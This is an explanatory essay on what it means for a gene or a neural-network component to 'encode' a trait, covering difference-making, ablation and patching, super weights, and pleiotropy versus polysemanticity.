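# Whether one component can be said to encode one trait, in neural networks and in genetics

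## Genes, neurons and what it means to say that one encodes a trait

A trait is an observable characteristic of an organism or an AI model, such as the colour of a flower, a disease, or a habit of flattering the user. Geneticists have spoken of "a gene for" a trait for more than a century. Researchers who study the inside of artificial neural networks now speak similarly of a neuron that encodes sentiment or a circuit that encodes refusal. Both kinds of claim link one component of a very large system to one thing the whole system does. Such a claim can mean several different things, and evidence that is good enough for one meaning may be weak for another.

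### From a gene to a trait

An organism's genome is its full set of DNA, a long molecule that stores information in the order of four chemical letters. A gene, in the most common modern sense, is a stretch of DNA that a cell can use to make a product, usually a protein. The cell copies the stretch into RNA, a related molecule, and then reads the RNA three letters at a time. Each triplet specifies one amino acid, and the finished chain of amino acids folds into the protein. Geneticists call this process gene expression. Alleles are alternative versions of the same gene. The alleles an individual carries are its genotype, and its observable characteristics are its phenotype.

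Gregor Mendel, whose pea crosses in the 1850s and 1860s became the model for genetics, compared plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled ones. Molecular biologists later found the gene responsible. Its usual allele produces an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that helps build starch. In the other allele, an inserted piece of DNA disrupts the gene. A seed with two disrupted copies makes less starch and keeps more sugar. The sugar draws in water while the seed grows, so the seed swells and then wrinkles when it dries. One working copy is enough to keep the seed round.

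The DNA here corresponds to the enzyme letter by letter, while the wrinkle appears only after a series of chemical changes and drying. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) make the same distinction in *The Genomic Code*. They argue that a gene is literally a blueprint for its protein, but that no such blueprint exists for the form of the body. Form arises through development, in which one fertilised cell divides and its descendants become different from one another. Much of this depends on when and where cells express each gene, which is partly controlled by short DNA sequences that regulatory proteins bind to. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, strongly expresses its genes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, its preferred food, is absent. Most regulation in animals is less clear-cut. It is graded and noisy, and embryos reuse the same regulatory proteins in different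 combinations in different tissues.

### From weights to behaviour

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ that bends the response (a common choice turns every negative sum into zero):

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

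The output a is the neuron's activation. Weights stay the same once training has ended, and activations change with every input.

Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text in layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains that the model holds a long list of numbers at each position in the text, and every layer reads the list and adds its own output to it. Because the layers share this running total, researchers often look for meaning in a direction, a weighted combination of the numbers treated as one quantity. They read a direction v from a list h by computing v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, and they push the model along it by adding a multiple of v to h. A single neuron is the special case in which every coefficient but one is zero. A feature is the property of the input or of the model's state that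 such a quantity represents, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task.

No programmer chooses the weights. Training usually starts from random values and a measure of error L, which for a language model is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that really comes next. Gradient descent then changes every weight by a small step against the slope of the error:

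wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · ∂L/∂wᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation works out all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network, so that a single batch of text can shift billions of weights at once, in whatever combination lowers the error. At no point does the procedure hand a topic or a disposition to a particular neuron. Natural selection is no tidier, since it keeps or discards a mutation according to how the whole organism fares. If one part does end up with one trait to itself, in either kind of system, that is something to discover, and there is no reason to presume it.

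### How the one-to-one idea arose

Many people have presumed that one gene encodes one trait. *A Gene for* (2006), by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, proposes five criteria for claims of the form "X is a gene for Y" and traces the phrase to preformationism, a theory of development that was influential in the seventeenth century. Preformationists held that the egg or the sperm already contained the parts of the adult in miniature, and that development only enlarged them. Each of these miniature parts, or germs, was therefore literally *for* one adult trait. When botanists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, some readers took his hereditary "elements" to be germs of this kind. The English biologist William Bateson wrote of "unit characters" that reproduction could rearrange, and Kendler attributes to him a 1902 passage that reads, "We can pull out the yellowness and plug in greenness." Early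 psychiatric geneticists in the United States went further and reported a Mendelian gene for nomadism.

Experimental geneticists soon had reason to be more careful. Wilhelm Johannsen, the Danish botanist who coined the word "gene" in 1909, used it to mean only a "something" in the reproductive cells that helps to determine a property of the organism. The entry *Gene* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how breeding experiments quickly showed that most genes affect many characters and that many genes influence each character. The experiments justified only one causal claim, that a difference in a gene led to one or more differences in the phenotype. This claim is much weaker than Bateson's about yellowness and greenness, but it has lasted much longer.

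George Beadle and Edward Tatum revived the one-to-one idea in chemical form in 1941, when they used X-rays to produce mutants of the bread mould *Neurospora*. Many mutants that could no longer live on a minimal medium grew again when given one particular nutrient, and further tests generally traced the failure to a single blocked step in making that nutrient. Beadle and Tatum inferred that each gene is responsible for one enzyme. This "one gene–one enzyme" hypothesis needed revision almost from the start. Some enzymes consist of several chains, each with its own gene, and after 1977 biologists learned that cells can cut and join the RNA from one gene in different ways to make different proteins. Still, the hypothesis was far closer to the truth than the idea of a gene for nomadism, largely because Beadle and Tatum had picked an effect close to the gene. The further a trait is from the DNA,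 the more other causes can influence it.

The corresponding idea in neuroscience is that one neuron, or a handful, responds to one person or concept. Such neurons are called "grandmother cells", after a comic story that Jerome Lettvin, a neurophysiologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told students in about 1969. In it, a surgeon removes all the cells that stand for a patient's mother from the patient's brain, then moves on to "grandmother cells". In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons somewhat like these in epilepsy patients, which fired at very different pictures of the same celebrity, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. But a patient could view only a limited number of pictures in a session, so the recordings could not show that a cell responded to nothing else. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers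 have largely abandoned the localised view for a distributed one, in which many units together represent each thing.

Research on artificial networks revived, for a while, the idea that one neuron can encode one thing. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues examined individual neurons in text-predicting networks and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network, without sentiment labels, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found one unit whose activation followed whether a review was favourable or hostile. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated praise or complaints to match. This "sentiment neuron" became the standard example of a neuron that encodes one thing.

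Researchers later found that many neurons in larger models respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if networks store more features than they have neurons (an idea called superposition). Their interest then moved from neurons to directions. The single neuron is still a useful unit of study, however. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in one type of transformer layer give as sparse a description of what the model computes as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A sparse description needs only a few parts at a time, but each of those parts may still have more than one job.

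### What "encodes" can mean

The claim that the sentiment neuron encodes favourable tone could mean any of the following, ordered from weakest to strongest.

- The neuron correlates with tone: its activation is high when a review is favourable and low when it is hostile.
- The neuron makes a difference to tone: if one changes its activation and holds the weights and the preceding text fixed, the network writes in a different tone.
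- The neuron is a specific cause of tone: many different settings of its activation produce correspondingly many shades of praise and complaint.
- The neuron codes for or represents tone: the rest of the network uses its value as a stand-in for the tone of the text so far, and the stand-in can be wrong, as when a reviewer is being sarcastic.
- The neuron has tone as its function: training gave it the weights it has because tracking tone improved the network's predictions.

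Claims further down the list generally require more evidence, but the order is rough. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, so a part can have a function without currently making the corresponding difference. The OpenAI experiments mostly test correlation and difference-making. Fixing the unit at two values is enough to show that it affects tone, but not how finely it controls tone.

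People in both fields often make the stronger claims when they have evidence only for the weakest. Kendler notes in *A Gene for* that the usual basis for "X is a gene for Y" is an association test, which compares how often a DNA variant occurs in patients and in healthy controls. A significant result does not show how, or even whether, the gene acts on the disease. The counterpart in networks is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues would call a neuron a neuron for "blue" only if its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if manipulating it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Their standard requires difference-making and a kind of exclusiveness as well as correlation.

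Saying that one component encodes one trait implies that the component has no other notable effect and that no other component has the same effect. The word "encodes" alone implies neither. A disrupted allele can make a pea wrinkled even if both are false. Similarly, Barez and colleagues warn that a direction researchers can use to make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them may be only one of several structures in the model involved in refusal.

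Representation is harder to define than correlation or difference-making, and philosophers disagree about how much genes represent. Peter Godfrey-Smith, for example, holds that genes code for the amino-acid sequences of proteins but not for anything further along the path to a trait. Function also raises a question about history, because two parts that now behave identically could be there for different reasons.

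### Genomes and weights compared

Several writers compare parts of neural networks to genes, but they do not all make the same comparison. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024) likens using mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. That approach is very powerful when it works, but some diseases have still resisted treatment. Tan would rather test treatments and see what helps, and points out that people practised inoculation long before Robert Koch worked on the germ theory of disease. Because this analogy is about how to do research, it could hold whether every neuron has exactly one job or none does.

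Chris Olah, a founder of circuits research, compares neural networks with biology in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a list he calls speculative and a rough note. He pairs weights with DNA in one entry and neurons with genes in another, because a gene can have several unrelated effects and a neuron can do several unrelated things. In a third, he treats a network's features as its genes, which compete during training much as genes compete under selection.

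Models of gene regulation show how to accept both of the first two pairings, even though they seem to conflict. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, point out that biologists generally model the expression of a gene as a non-linear weighted sum of the expression of other genes, the same form as the equation for a neuron's activation. *Reverse Engineering of Gene Regulatory Networks*, a comparison of methods for working out which genes regulate which, describes a neural network in which each node represents a gene, the node's value is the gene's level of expression, and each weight is the strength with which one gene regulates another. In Mitchell and Cheney's version, the weights depend on how strongly regulatory proteins bind to DNA, which the DNA sequence determines.

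The most useful comparison is between weights and the genome, and between activations and gene expression. A liver cell and a nerve cell have nearly the same genome but express different genes. Similarly, a language model uses the same weights to translate a poem and to correct a spreadsheet, but different neurons are active. Altering a weight is like introducing a mutation, because the change persists whatever the input. Overwriting an activation during one run is more like temporarily blocking or forcing a gene's expression, which leaves the DNA unchanged. The claim that a neuron encodes a trait could refer to its weights or its activation, so it helps to specify which.

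Computer programs have the same division. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. A neuron or a direction then corresponds to a variable. Since a variable's purpose is to hold a value that stands for something, this comparison suits claims about representation better than the genetic one does, but the genetic one is a better reminder that no designer assigned functions to the parts.

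The analogy between a genome and a network's weights fails in one important way, though, because a genome builds a brain that then learns, while the weights are themselves what has been learned. An animal's experience changes the connections between its nerve cells but leaves its DNA sequence essentially unchanged. Olah therefore treats the nervous system as a fast kind of learning that evolution built on top of its own slow kind. Mitchell and Cheney point out that an organism inherits the result of its ancestors' evolution, while a machine-learning model usually starts from random weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that conventional networks have no true inheritance and none of the constraints that development imposes. The closest biological counterpart to a trained weight, judged by how it arises, is the strength of a connection between two nerve cells.

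One can build artificial systems either way. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways small language models might reproduce. In one, the weights are the genome, and the offspring receive mutated copies. In another, the genome is a short program that trains the offspring, so it specifies how to learn the weights rather than the weights themselves. The simplest such program is 1,791 bytes long and produces a network with nearly 1.2 million weights. Animals are much more like this second design. Mitchell and Cheney observe that a genome does not hold enough information to list the position and type of every cell in the body, so most of the detail has to arise during development.

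An allele that acts early in development may affect an adult mainly through the body it helped to build, so repairing the gene in the adult may not undo the effect. In a trained network, a changed weight takes effect on the next input that reaches it. Researchers can therefore alter one part of the network, run the same text again and compare the results, without months of growth in between during which the rest of the system could adjust.

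## Making a difference: what knockouts and ablations show

The claim that a part makes a difference to a trait has an exact form. Write T(s, B) for the trait a system shows when the part is in state s and everything else, including the system's surroundings, is in state B. The part makes a difference to the trait, for the states s and s′ and the background B, if

T(s, B) ≠ T(s′, B)

Where chance plays a role, T stands for a probability distribution, such as a person's risk of a disease or the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word. The part then makes a difference if changing it shifts the distribution.

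No causal claim about a component is weaker than the claim that it makes a difference to a trait. Even so, the claim holds only for two particular states of the component and a particular background, and people usually mention neither in everyday talk about genes and neurons.

### Genes for differences

The philosopher Mary Midgley complained in 1979 that the theory of the selfish gene requires behaviour to divide into units, each controlled by a single gene. Dawkins (1981) replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* that when geneticists speak of a gene for brown eyes, they mean that an allele is responsible for the difference in eye colour between people who have it and people who have an alternative, in a normal environment and alongside the other genes common in the population. They never mean that the gene affects nothing else or that it makes the pigment unaided. Eyes and their pigment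 need a vast number of genes. If everyone had two copies of the same allele and no other eye colour ever occurred, "a gene for brown eyes" would strictly mean nothing.

On this reading the trait can be as complicated as one likes, because a difference between two very complicated behaviours can have a simple cause. Dawkins imagines an allele that always causes a brain lesion and, through it, dyslexia. The usual allele at that site would then count as a gene for reading, although it contains no information about letters or words. In a tribe where almost everybody had the damaging allele, the few people with the usual one would be the only readers, and if everyone had the chance to go to school, literacy would follow Mendel's laws. Dawkins knew of no such gene. An allele is named after whichever of its effects is convenient, and people in the Pleistocene might have called the damaging allele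 a gene for being unable to read animal footprints.

Dawkins also compares the genome to a recipe. If a baker changes one word of the recipe and bakes a hundred cakes from each version, that word is responsible for every consistent difference between the two batches, even though no crumb of a cake corresponds to it.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher turned this idea into a definition in 1988. According to Kaplan and Pigliucci's *Genes ‘for’ Phenotypes* (2001), they held that a site on a chromosome affects a trait if swapping alleles there changes the trait in "standard environments". Kaplan and Pigliucci object that calling a gene *for* a trait is a claim about function, and is proper only if natural selection has maintained the gene because of that trait. They add that it could be disputed which environments are standard and why those should have priority.

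In *Not Your Parents' Web of Life*, a review of a later book by Dawkins, Shalizi gives two ways to avoid the reference to context. One can treat the usual context as fixed, or one can call a gene "for" a trait if its alleles lead to different distributions of the trait in any context. The second definition is too easy to satisfy, because for almost any gene, one could probably find some combination of other genes and surroundings in which it affects height.

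Fixing the context has its own difficulty, as phenylketonuria illustrates. People with this disease have two defective copies of the gene for phenylalanine hydroxylase, an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid common in food. Orgogozo, Morizot and Martin (2015) point out in *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships* that in countries with less developed medicine, these people have serious problems, including seizures and intellectual disability. In most developed countries, doctors diagnose them at birth and restrict the phenylalanine in their diet, and they develop normally and have a normal lifespan. The gene therefore makes the difference between health and disability among children on an ordinary diet, while the diet makes that difference among children with two defective copies. Whether the gene has this effect in a "standard environment" depends on whether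 that environment includes newborn screening and the restricted diet that follows.

Sometimes the environment even reverses the effect. Orgogozo and colleagues cite an allele of thale cress, a small plant geneticists often study, that speeds up growth in acidic soil but severely stunts the roots in normal soil.

They conclude that a genetic difference explains a difference in a trait, never the trait itself, and they call this the differential view. One person's brown hair depends on the enzymes that make pigment, on cells in which those enzymes can work, on a supply of raw material and on how much sun the person gets, so no single gene accounts for it. The difference between that hair and someone else's lighter hair may still be due to one gene, though it could also be due to age or dye. Nicholson (2026), in *The Organism as a System*, makes the same point about eyes. Genetic analysis can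 explain why someone has blue eyes rather than brown ones, but not why the person has eyes. At the molecular level there are no genes for blue eyes, because blue results when a person cannot make enough of the pigment melanin for brown.

People who ignore this tend to name a gene after whatever goes wrong without it. Orgogozo and colleagues ask whether we should then call a gene a "life gene" if mutating it is lethal. The name would be useless because a great many genes would qualify, each for a different reason. The genes for histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, are a good example. Variation in the parts of these genes that matter for binding DNA may have been important early in the evolution of complex cells, but the only variation there that now has any effect is lethal. These sequences therefore explain none of the differences between living animals, even though animals cannot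 live without them.

Calling BRCA1 the "gene for breast cancer" is misleading in another way. Its protein protects the genome and so helps to *prevent* cancer, as Nicholson notes, and the risk goes up when the protein fails. According to Radick, in *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, the idea that genes simply make traits has survived more than a century of correction by biologists, largely because genetics courses traditionally start with Mendel.

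### Ablation and patching, step by step

Researchers test the parts of a network in much the same way. For an ablation, they choose a set of prompts and something to measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer. They run the prompts through the intact model and record the measurement M. Then they run the same prompts again, but whenever the network computes the activation a of the chosen part, they overwrite it with a replacement value r before later layers can use it. The effect of the ablation is the average change:

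effect = average over prompts p of [ M(p, with a set to r) − M(p) ]

Here, the two states in the definition of a difference-maker are the activation's own value and r, and the background is the rest of the network and the prompts.

In activation patching, the replacement value r comes from a second prompt. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher runs the Colosseum sentence and stores the activations, then runs the Eiffel Tower sentence, copies in one stored activation at the matching place, and checks whether "Rome" becomes more likely. If it does, the difference in that activation accounts for some of the difference between the two answers. Patching is the closest counterpart in a network to swapping two naturally occurring alleles, although the change lasts for only one run. Setting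 an activation to zero is closer to a knockout.

The choice of r can decide the result. Take a neuron that outputs 3 on every input. It carries no information about the input, because nobody could tell one text from another by looking at it. Suppose that a later unit doubles this output, adds it to a signal u that varies between 0 and 5, subtracts 6, and turns any negative result into zero:

output = max(0, u + 2a − 6)

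When the neuron's value a is 3, the unit passes u on unchanged. If a researcher sets a to 0, the unit computes u − 6, which is negative for every possible u, so its output is always zero and everything that relied on u breaks. Setting a to its average, which is 3, changes nothing, and neither does patching in the neuron's value from another prompt.

So one researcher could report that the neuron is essential and another that it does nothing, and both would be right about the comparison they made. The later unit needs a constant of about this size, and the neuron happens to supply it. The neuron is rather like a histone gene, which is indispensable but explains no differences between living animals.

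The choice of prompts matters as much as the replacement value. Suppose the researchers had used only English prose, and the same neuron drops to 0 on computer code. Then the neuron carries information about whether the text is code, and patching its value from a program into a novel would have a drastic effect. The average over English prose would never have revealed this. Shalizi's "any context" also has a network version. If researchers can choose any replacement value, they can ruin nearly any output by setting nearly any neuron's activation to a million.

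*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the results of activation patching can depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and what measurement they use. A statement such as "this neuron matters for arithmetic" is therefore incomplete without details of what replaced the neuron's activation and which prompts the researchers ran.

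### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a careful ablation can suggest the wrong account of a part, which is easiest to see in a machine that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation covers all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, the switches from which it is built. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

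Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only one. Calling one of these the *Donkey Kong* transistor would repeat the mistake psychiatry made when it inferred a gene for nomadism.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specific to a game. A game's need for a particular transistor is only indirect evidence of what that transistor does, and the pattern is unlikely to hold for other games. They had compared just three games, so finding that only *Donkey Kong* needed a transistor meant that the other two did not. They suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the processor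 repeat a single mathematical operation, leaving only one function to disrupt.

Brains differ from this chip in redundancy and robustness, so we should not expect the same proportions of fatal and harmless lesions in them. But greater tolerance of damage would not make the inference any better. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, finds that all those with no picture have a damaged video card, and correctly concludes that the monitor needs the card, but still has no idea how the computer works.

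### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one weight, a single number among billions, can destroy a language model's ability to generate text. The model's accuracy on test questions falls to the level of guessing, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises roughly a thousandfold. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

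In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) saw the same collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell much less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, because a model that can no longer write may still be able to rank four fixed answers. The smaller OLMo-1B dropped from about 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In five other models, the researchers chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. Some models may have no such weight, or size may be a poor way to find it.

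It is hard to think of a trait that the super weight could encode. Removing it damages nearly everything the model does, so it is a "life gene" at best. Most likely, it works much like the neuron that always outputs 3. Subramanian and colleagues recount that earlier researchers had noticed a few enormous activations in language models that stay the same whatever the input. Yu and colleagues traced activation outliers of this kind back to super weights. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights caused the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried. If the rest of the network depends on a constant, removing it will wreck the output even though the constant carried no information about any particular text.

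If a super weight stored what the model knows, training it should be an efficient way to teach the model something new. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by freezing almost the whole network and training only between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights, which they treat as its super weights. Accuracy fell to chance in both OLMo models, whereas training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from about 61% to 64%. The test is imperfect because they selected thousands of weights by size, and their own removal experiments had shown that large weights are not always important. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the weights whose removal does the most damage are the ones to train to change what a model does.

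The original value may not be necessary. In *Superweight Surgery*, an experimenter deleted the super weight from OLMo-1B and trained a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered around 93% of the lost performance by compensating for the deleted weight rather than relearning it. Models can also depend heavily on a few components larger than single weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* examines models that send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and reports that a very small number of those experts are pivotal.

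### Relevance and role

Hu and colleagues offer terms for what these cases have in common. A part is causally *relevant* to a behaviour if changing the part affects the behaviour. Its causal *role* is the operation it performs in producing that behaviour. Ablation, patching and steering can all establish relevance, but the same effect may be consistent with several roles.

Suppose that removing a neuron makes a model answer French questions in English. The neuron might detect that the question is in French, select the language of the reply, or just supply a constant that some later part needs. The ablation alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but further experiments can. If the neuron detects French, the model should also have trouble naming the language of a passage without it. If the neuron only selects the reply language, the model should still identify French correctly, but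 say so in English. If the neuron supplies a constant, replacing its activation with the average should do no harm.

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state the operation they think the part performs, then work out where and when an intervention should have effects, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. For the *Donkey Kong* transistor, a reasonable hypothesis might be that it helps to carry a digit when the chip adds two numbers, whatever game is running. Removing it should then produce wrong sums in any program that needs that carry, and leave other sums correct.

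Hu and colleagues give a warning example from zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence one region of the bird's brain, its song is disrupted at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. If the region were indispensable for singing, destroying it should be at least as harmful as silencing it. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to sudden silencing disrupting circuits further downstream. The size of an effect therefore depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on what the part was doing. Ablations in language models have the same problem, because later components can partly make up for what is missing, by amounts that vary with the input.

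### Why the weak claim is still useful

Claims about difference-making can be true even if all of this is right, and the best argument for them is that they are testable. Once two researchers agree on the alternatives, the background and the measurement, an experiment can settle whether the part makes a difference, even if they disagree about representation or function. Claims about what a part is *for* are usually harder to settle.

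Natural selection also works on differences. Dawkins points out that if some antelopes run faster than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, predators can catch the slow ones in every generation without the herd getting any faster. Breeders depend on genetic differences too. Variation in the gene *myostatin* affects muscle size in cattle, sheep, pigs, dogs, horses and humans, according to Orgogozo and colleagues. A farmer who wants heavier cattle has to know which allele goes with more muscle in that breed and under those conditions, but not how an embryo builds muscle.

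Diagnosis works in a similar way. The defective gene in phenylketonuria makes a difference to babies on an ordinary diet, so a test for the disease can identify those who need a special one. Women with one working and one mutant copy of *BRCA1* have up to an 80% risk of breast or ovarian cancer by the age of 70. That figure is worth knowing even though, as Nicholson stresses, the mutation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. Nicholson severely criticises gene-centred biology but observes that genes still serve as markers of differences between people in clinical testing.

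Engineers, too, can use the super weight without a theory of what it does. When they compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, it can perform better if they keep the huge activations linked to that weight at high precision.

Showing that a component makes a difference is enough for editing a model if researchers tested the edit they intend to make, on inputs like those the model will receive in use, but not if they tested some other change. For example, setting a super weight to zero has an enormous effect, but the training experiments suggest that making a small adjustment to it is not a powerful way to improve the model. An edit that successfully changes one behaviour may also change others, just as a farmer who selects an allele for muscle also gets the allele's other effects.

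## One part with several effects: pleiotropy and polysemanticity

Geneticists call a gene or DNA variant pleiotropic if it affects several traits. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features of the input. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both poetry and dice. Pleiotropy and polysemanticity are both common, which makes it harder to claim that one component encodes one trait.

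People who defend the claim that one component encodes one trait usually reply that the researcher has picked the wrong component. A whole gene or a single neuron may be too crude a unit, and a better-chosen part might have only one effect. Whether this reply works depends on why the original component has several effects.

### One changed letter of DNA

Sickle-cell disease comes from one changed letter in the gene for beta-globin, part of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The change replaces one amino acid with another. When oxygen is low, the altered haemoglobin molecules stick together in stiff fibres, which bend the red cells into sickles. These cells break down early, which causes anaemia. They also block small blood vessels, which causes attacks of pain, strokes and damage to the spleen. The spleen damage makes patients more prone to infections.

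Patients usually have two copies of the sickle allele. People with one copy are generally healthy and have some protection against severe malaria, which is why the allele is common where malaria is or used to be. One could equally well call the allele a gene for anaemia, for strokes or for surviving malaria.

The allele causes most of the symptoms indirectly. It changes the haemoglobin, the haemoglobin bends the red cells, and the bent cells cause the symptoms. Geneticists call this mediated pleiotropy. They can test for it by changing the intermediate step while leaving the allele alone. A gene-editing treatment that regulators first approved in 2023 comes close to this test. It leaves the sickle mutation in place but makes the patient's cells produce a fetal form of haemoglobin, which keeps the fibres from forming. Most patients in the main trial then went at least a year without a severe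 attack of pain. If the allele caused the pain by some route that bypassed the red cells, the treatment should not have helped.

Other genes have several effects because the body uses the same protein in several places. Orgogozo and colleagues mention a variant of EDAR, a receptor protein, that in Asian populations is associated with hair thickness and the density of sweat and mammary glands. The change in hair does not cause the changes in the glands, so correcting one effect would leave the others. Such reuse is normal, since most genes are active in several tissues and at several stages of development, according to *Beyond Mendel*, a 2026 article on the links between genes and traits. In fruit flies, for instance, the HOX genes first lay out the body from head to tail and later regulate the development of the nerve cells that control movement.

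A variant can also appear pleiotropic because of its position in the genome. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together are usually inherited together. If one variant raises the risk of gout and its neighbour raises the risk of migraine, a study will link each variant to both diseases, even though each affects only one, because almost everyone who has one variant has the other.

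Mahdi, Chabchoub and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Analyses of GWAS Identify Five Key Pleiotropic Genes*, list six variants in the gene for the ABO blood groups that are associated with diseases including malaria, type 2 diabetes and pancreatic cancer. The six tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible. The most likely cause is a single missing DNA letter that gives people blood group O, and the other five variants may have no effect of their own.

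Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this problem because they can overwrite one neuron without changing its neighbour. But a version of it can arise in their data. If every text about chess also mentioned clocks, nobody could tell from the model's activations on those texts whether a direction represented chess or clocks.

### How common pleiotropy is

Genome-wide association studies search the genome for variants statistically associated with a trait. Mahdi and colleagues cite two earlier counts of genes associated with more than one trait. In the first, 44% of the genes in a large catalogue of these studies met that description. In the second, which covered more than 4,000 studies, 63% of genes did, but only 31% of single-letter variants.

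Genes should show more pleiotropy than variants, because different mutations in one gene can have different effects. In light-coated beach mice, for example, Orgogozo and colleagues describe separate mutations in the gene *Agouti* that affect the hue of the back, its brightness, the width of the tail stripe and the boundary between the dark back and the pale belly. The gene has four effects, but each mutation is associated with only one of them, so the one-to-one claim holds here if the unit is the mutation rather than the gene. It still fails for sickle-cell disease and EDAR, where a single mutation has all the effects. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (2020) argues that even people who define pleiotropy in terms of genes really mean that one mutation has several consequences.

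The choice of traits matters at least as much. *Genetic architecture of plasma metabolome in 254,825 individuals* (2025) found that 323 of 427 regions of the genome, or 76%, were associated with more than one trait. One region, around the gene *TRIB1*, was associated with 255. But all of these traits were levels of substances in the blood or ratios between those levels, which overlap a good deal. *Diversity and Scale*, a study of US veterans, started from variants that were very likely to be causal themselves rather than just located near a causal variant. Of the 3,201 variants it compared across traits, only 87 were associated with three or more. Exceptions included a variant of the gene *APOE* associated with 24 traits, among them Alzheimer's disease, cholesterol levels and cirrhosis of the liver.

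*Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how the amount of pleiotropy found depends on the list of traits. Two research groups had measured pleiotropy with data from the UK Biobank, a study of about half a million people. One group sorted traits into broad medical domains and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the genome. The other, which included some of the same researchers as the 2025 paper, first merged traits that tend to occur together in the same people, and found pleiotropy in 5.4%.

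Barbitoff and colleagues then compared association studies with a database of inherited human diseases, most of which result from severe damage to one gene. Only about 6% of the genes in the disease database had effects in a single category, compared with 60% and 41% in the two sets of association data. Part of the gap probably arises because a doctor who examines a child with a rare disease records everything unusual, whereas an association study has to distinguish each effect from chance separately.

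Geneticists disagree about whether pleiotropy is universal, so that every gene affects every trait at least slightly, or modular, so that each gene affects a limited group of related traits. Barbitoff and colleagues say that recent work favours the modular view. In all four of their datasets, the links between genes and traits clustered more than they would by chance, and the clustering was much stronger in the association data. *Network expansion of genetic associations defines a pleiotropy map* (2023) grouped genes by how their products interact and found 2,021 links between groups and traits. Of these links, 886 involved a group linked to only one trait, but each of the six most pleiotropic groups was linked to at least 56 traits.

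None of this rules out a great many effects too small to detect. A 2016 review, *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, argues that the two sides disagree about whether tiny effects matter biologically. It adds that effects on unmeasured traits go uncounted. An effect can also matter in some conditions and not in others. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* (2020) studied yeast that had adapted to particular laboratory conditions. It proposes that an adaptive mutation may change many things about the cell, only a few of which affect survival in the conditions where the mutation arose. The effects of the other changes show up when researchers move the yeast to different conditions.

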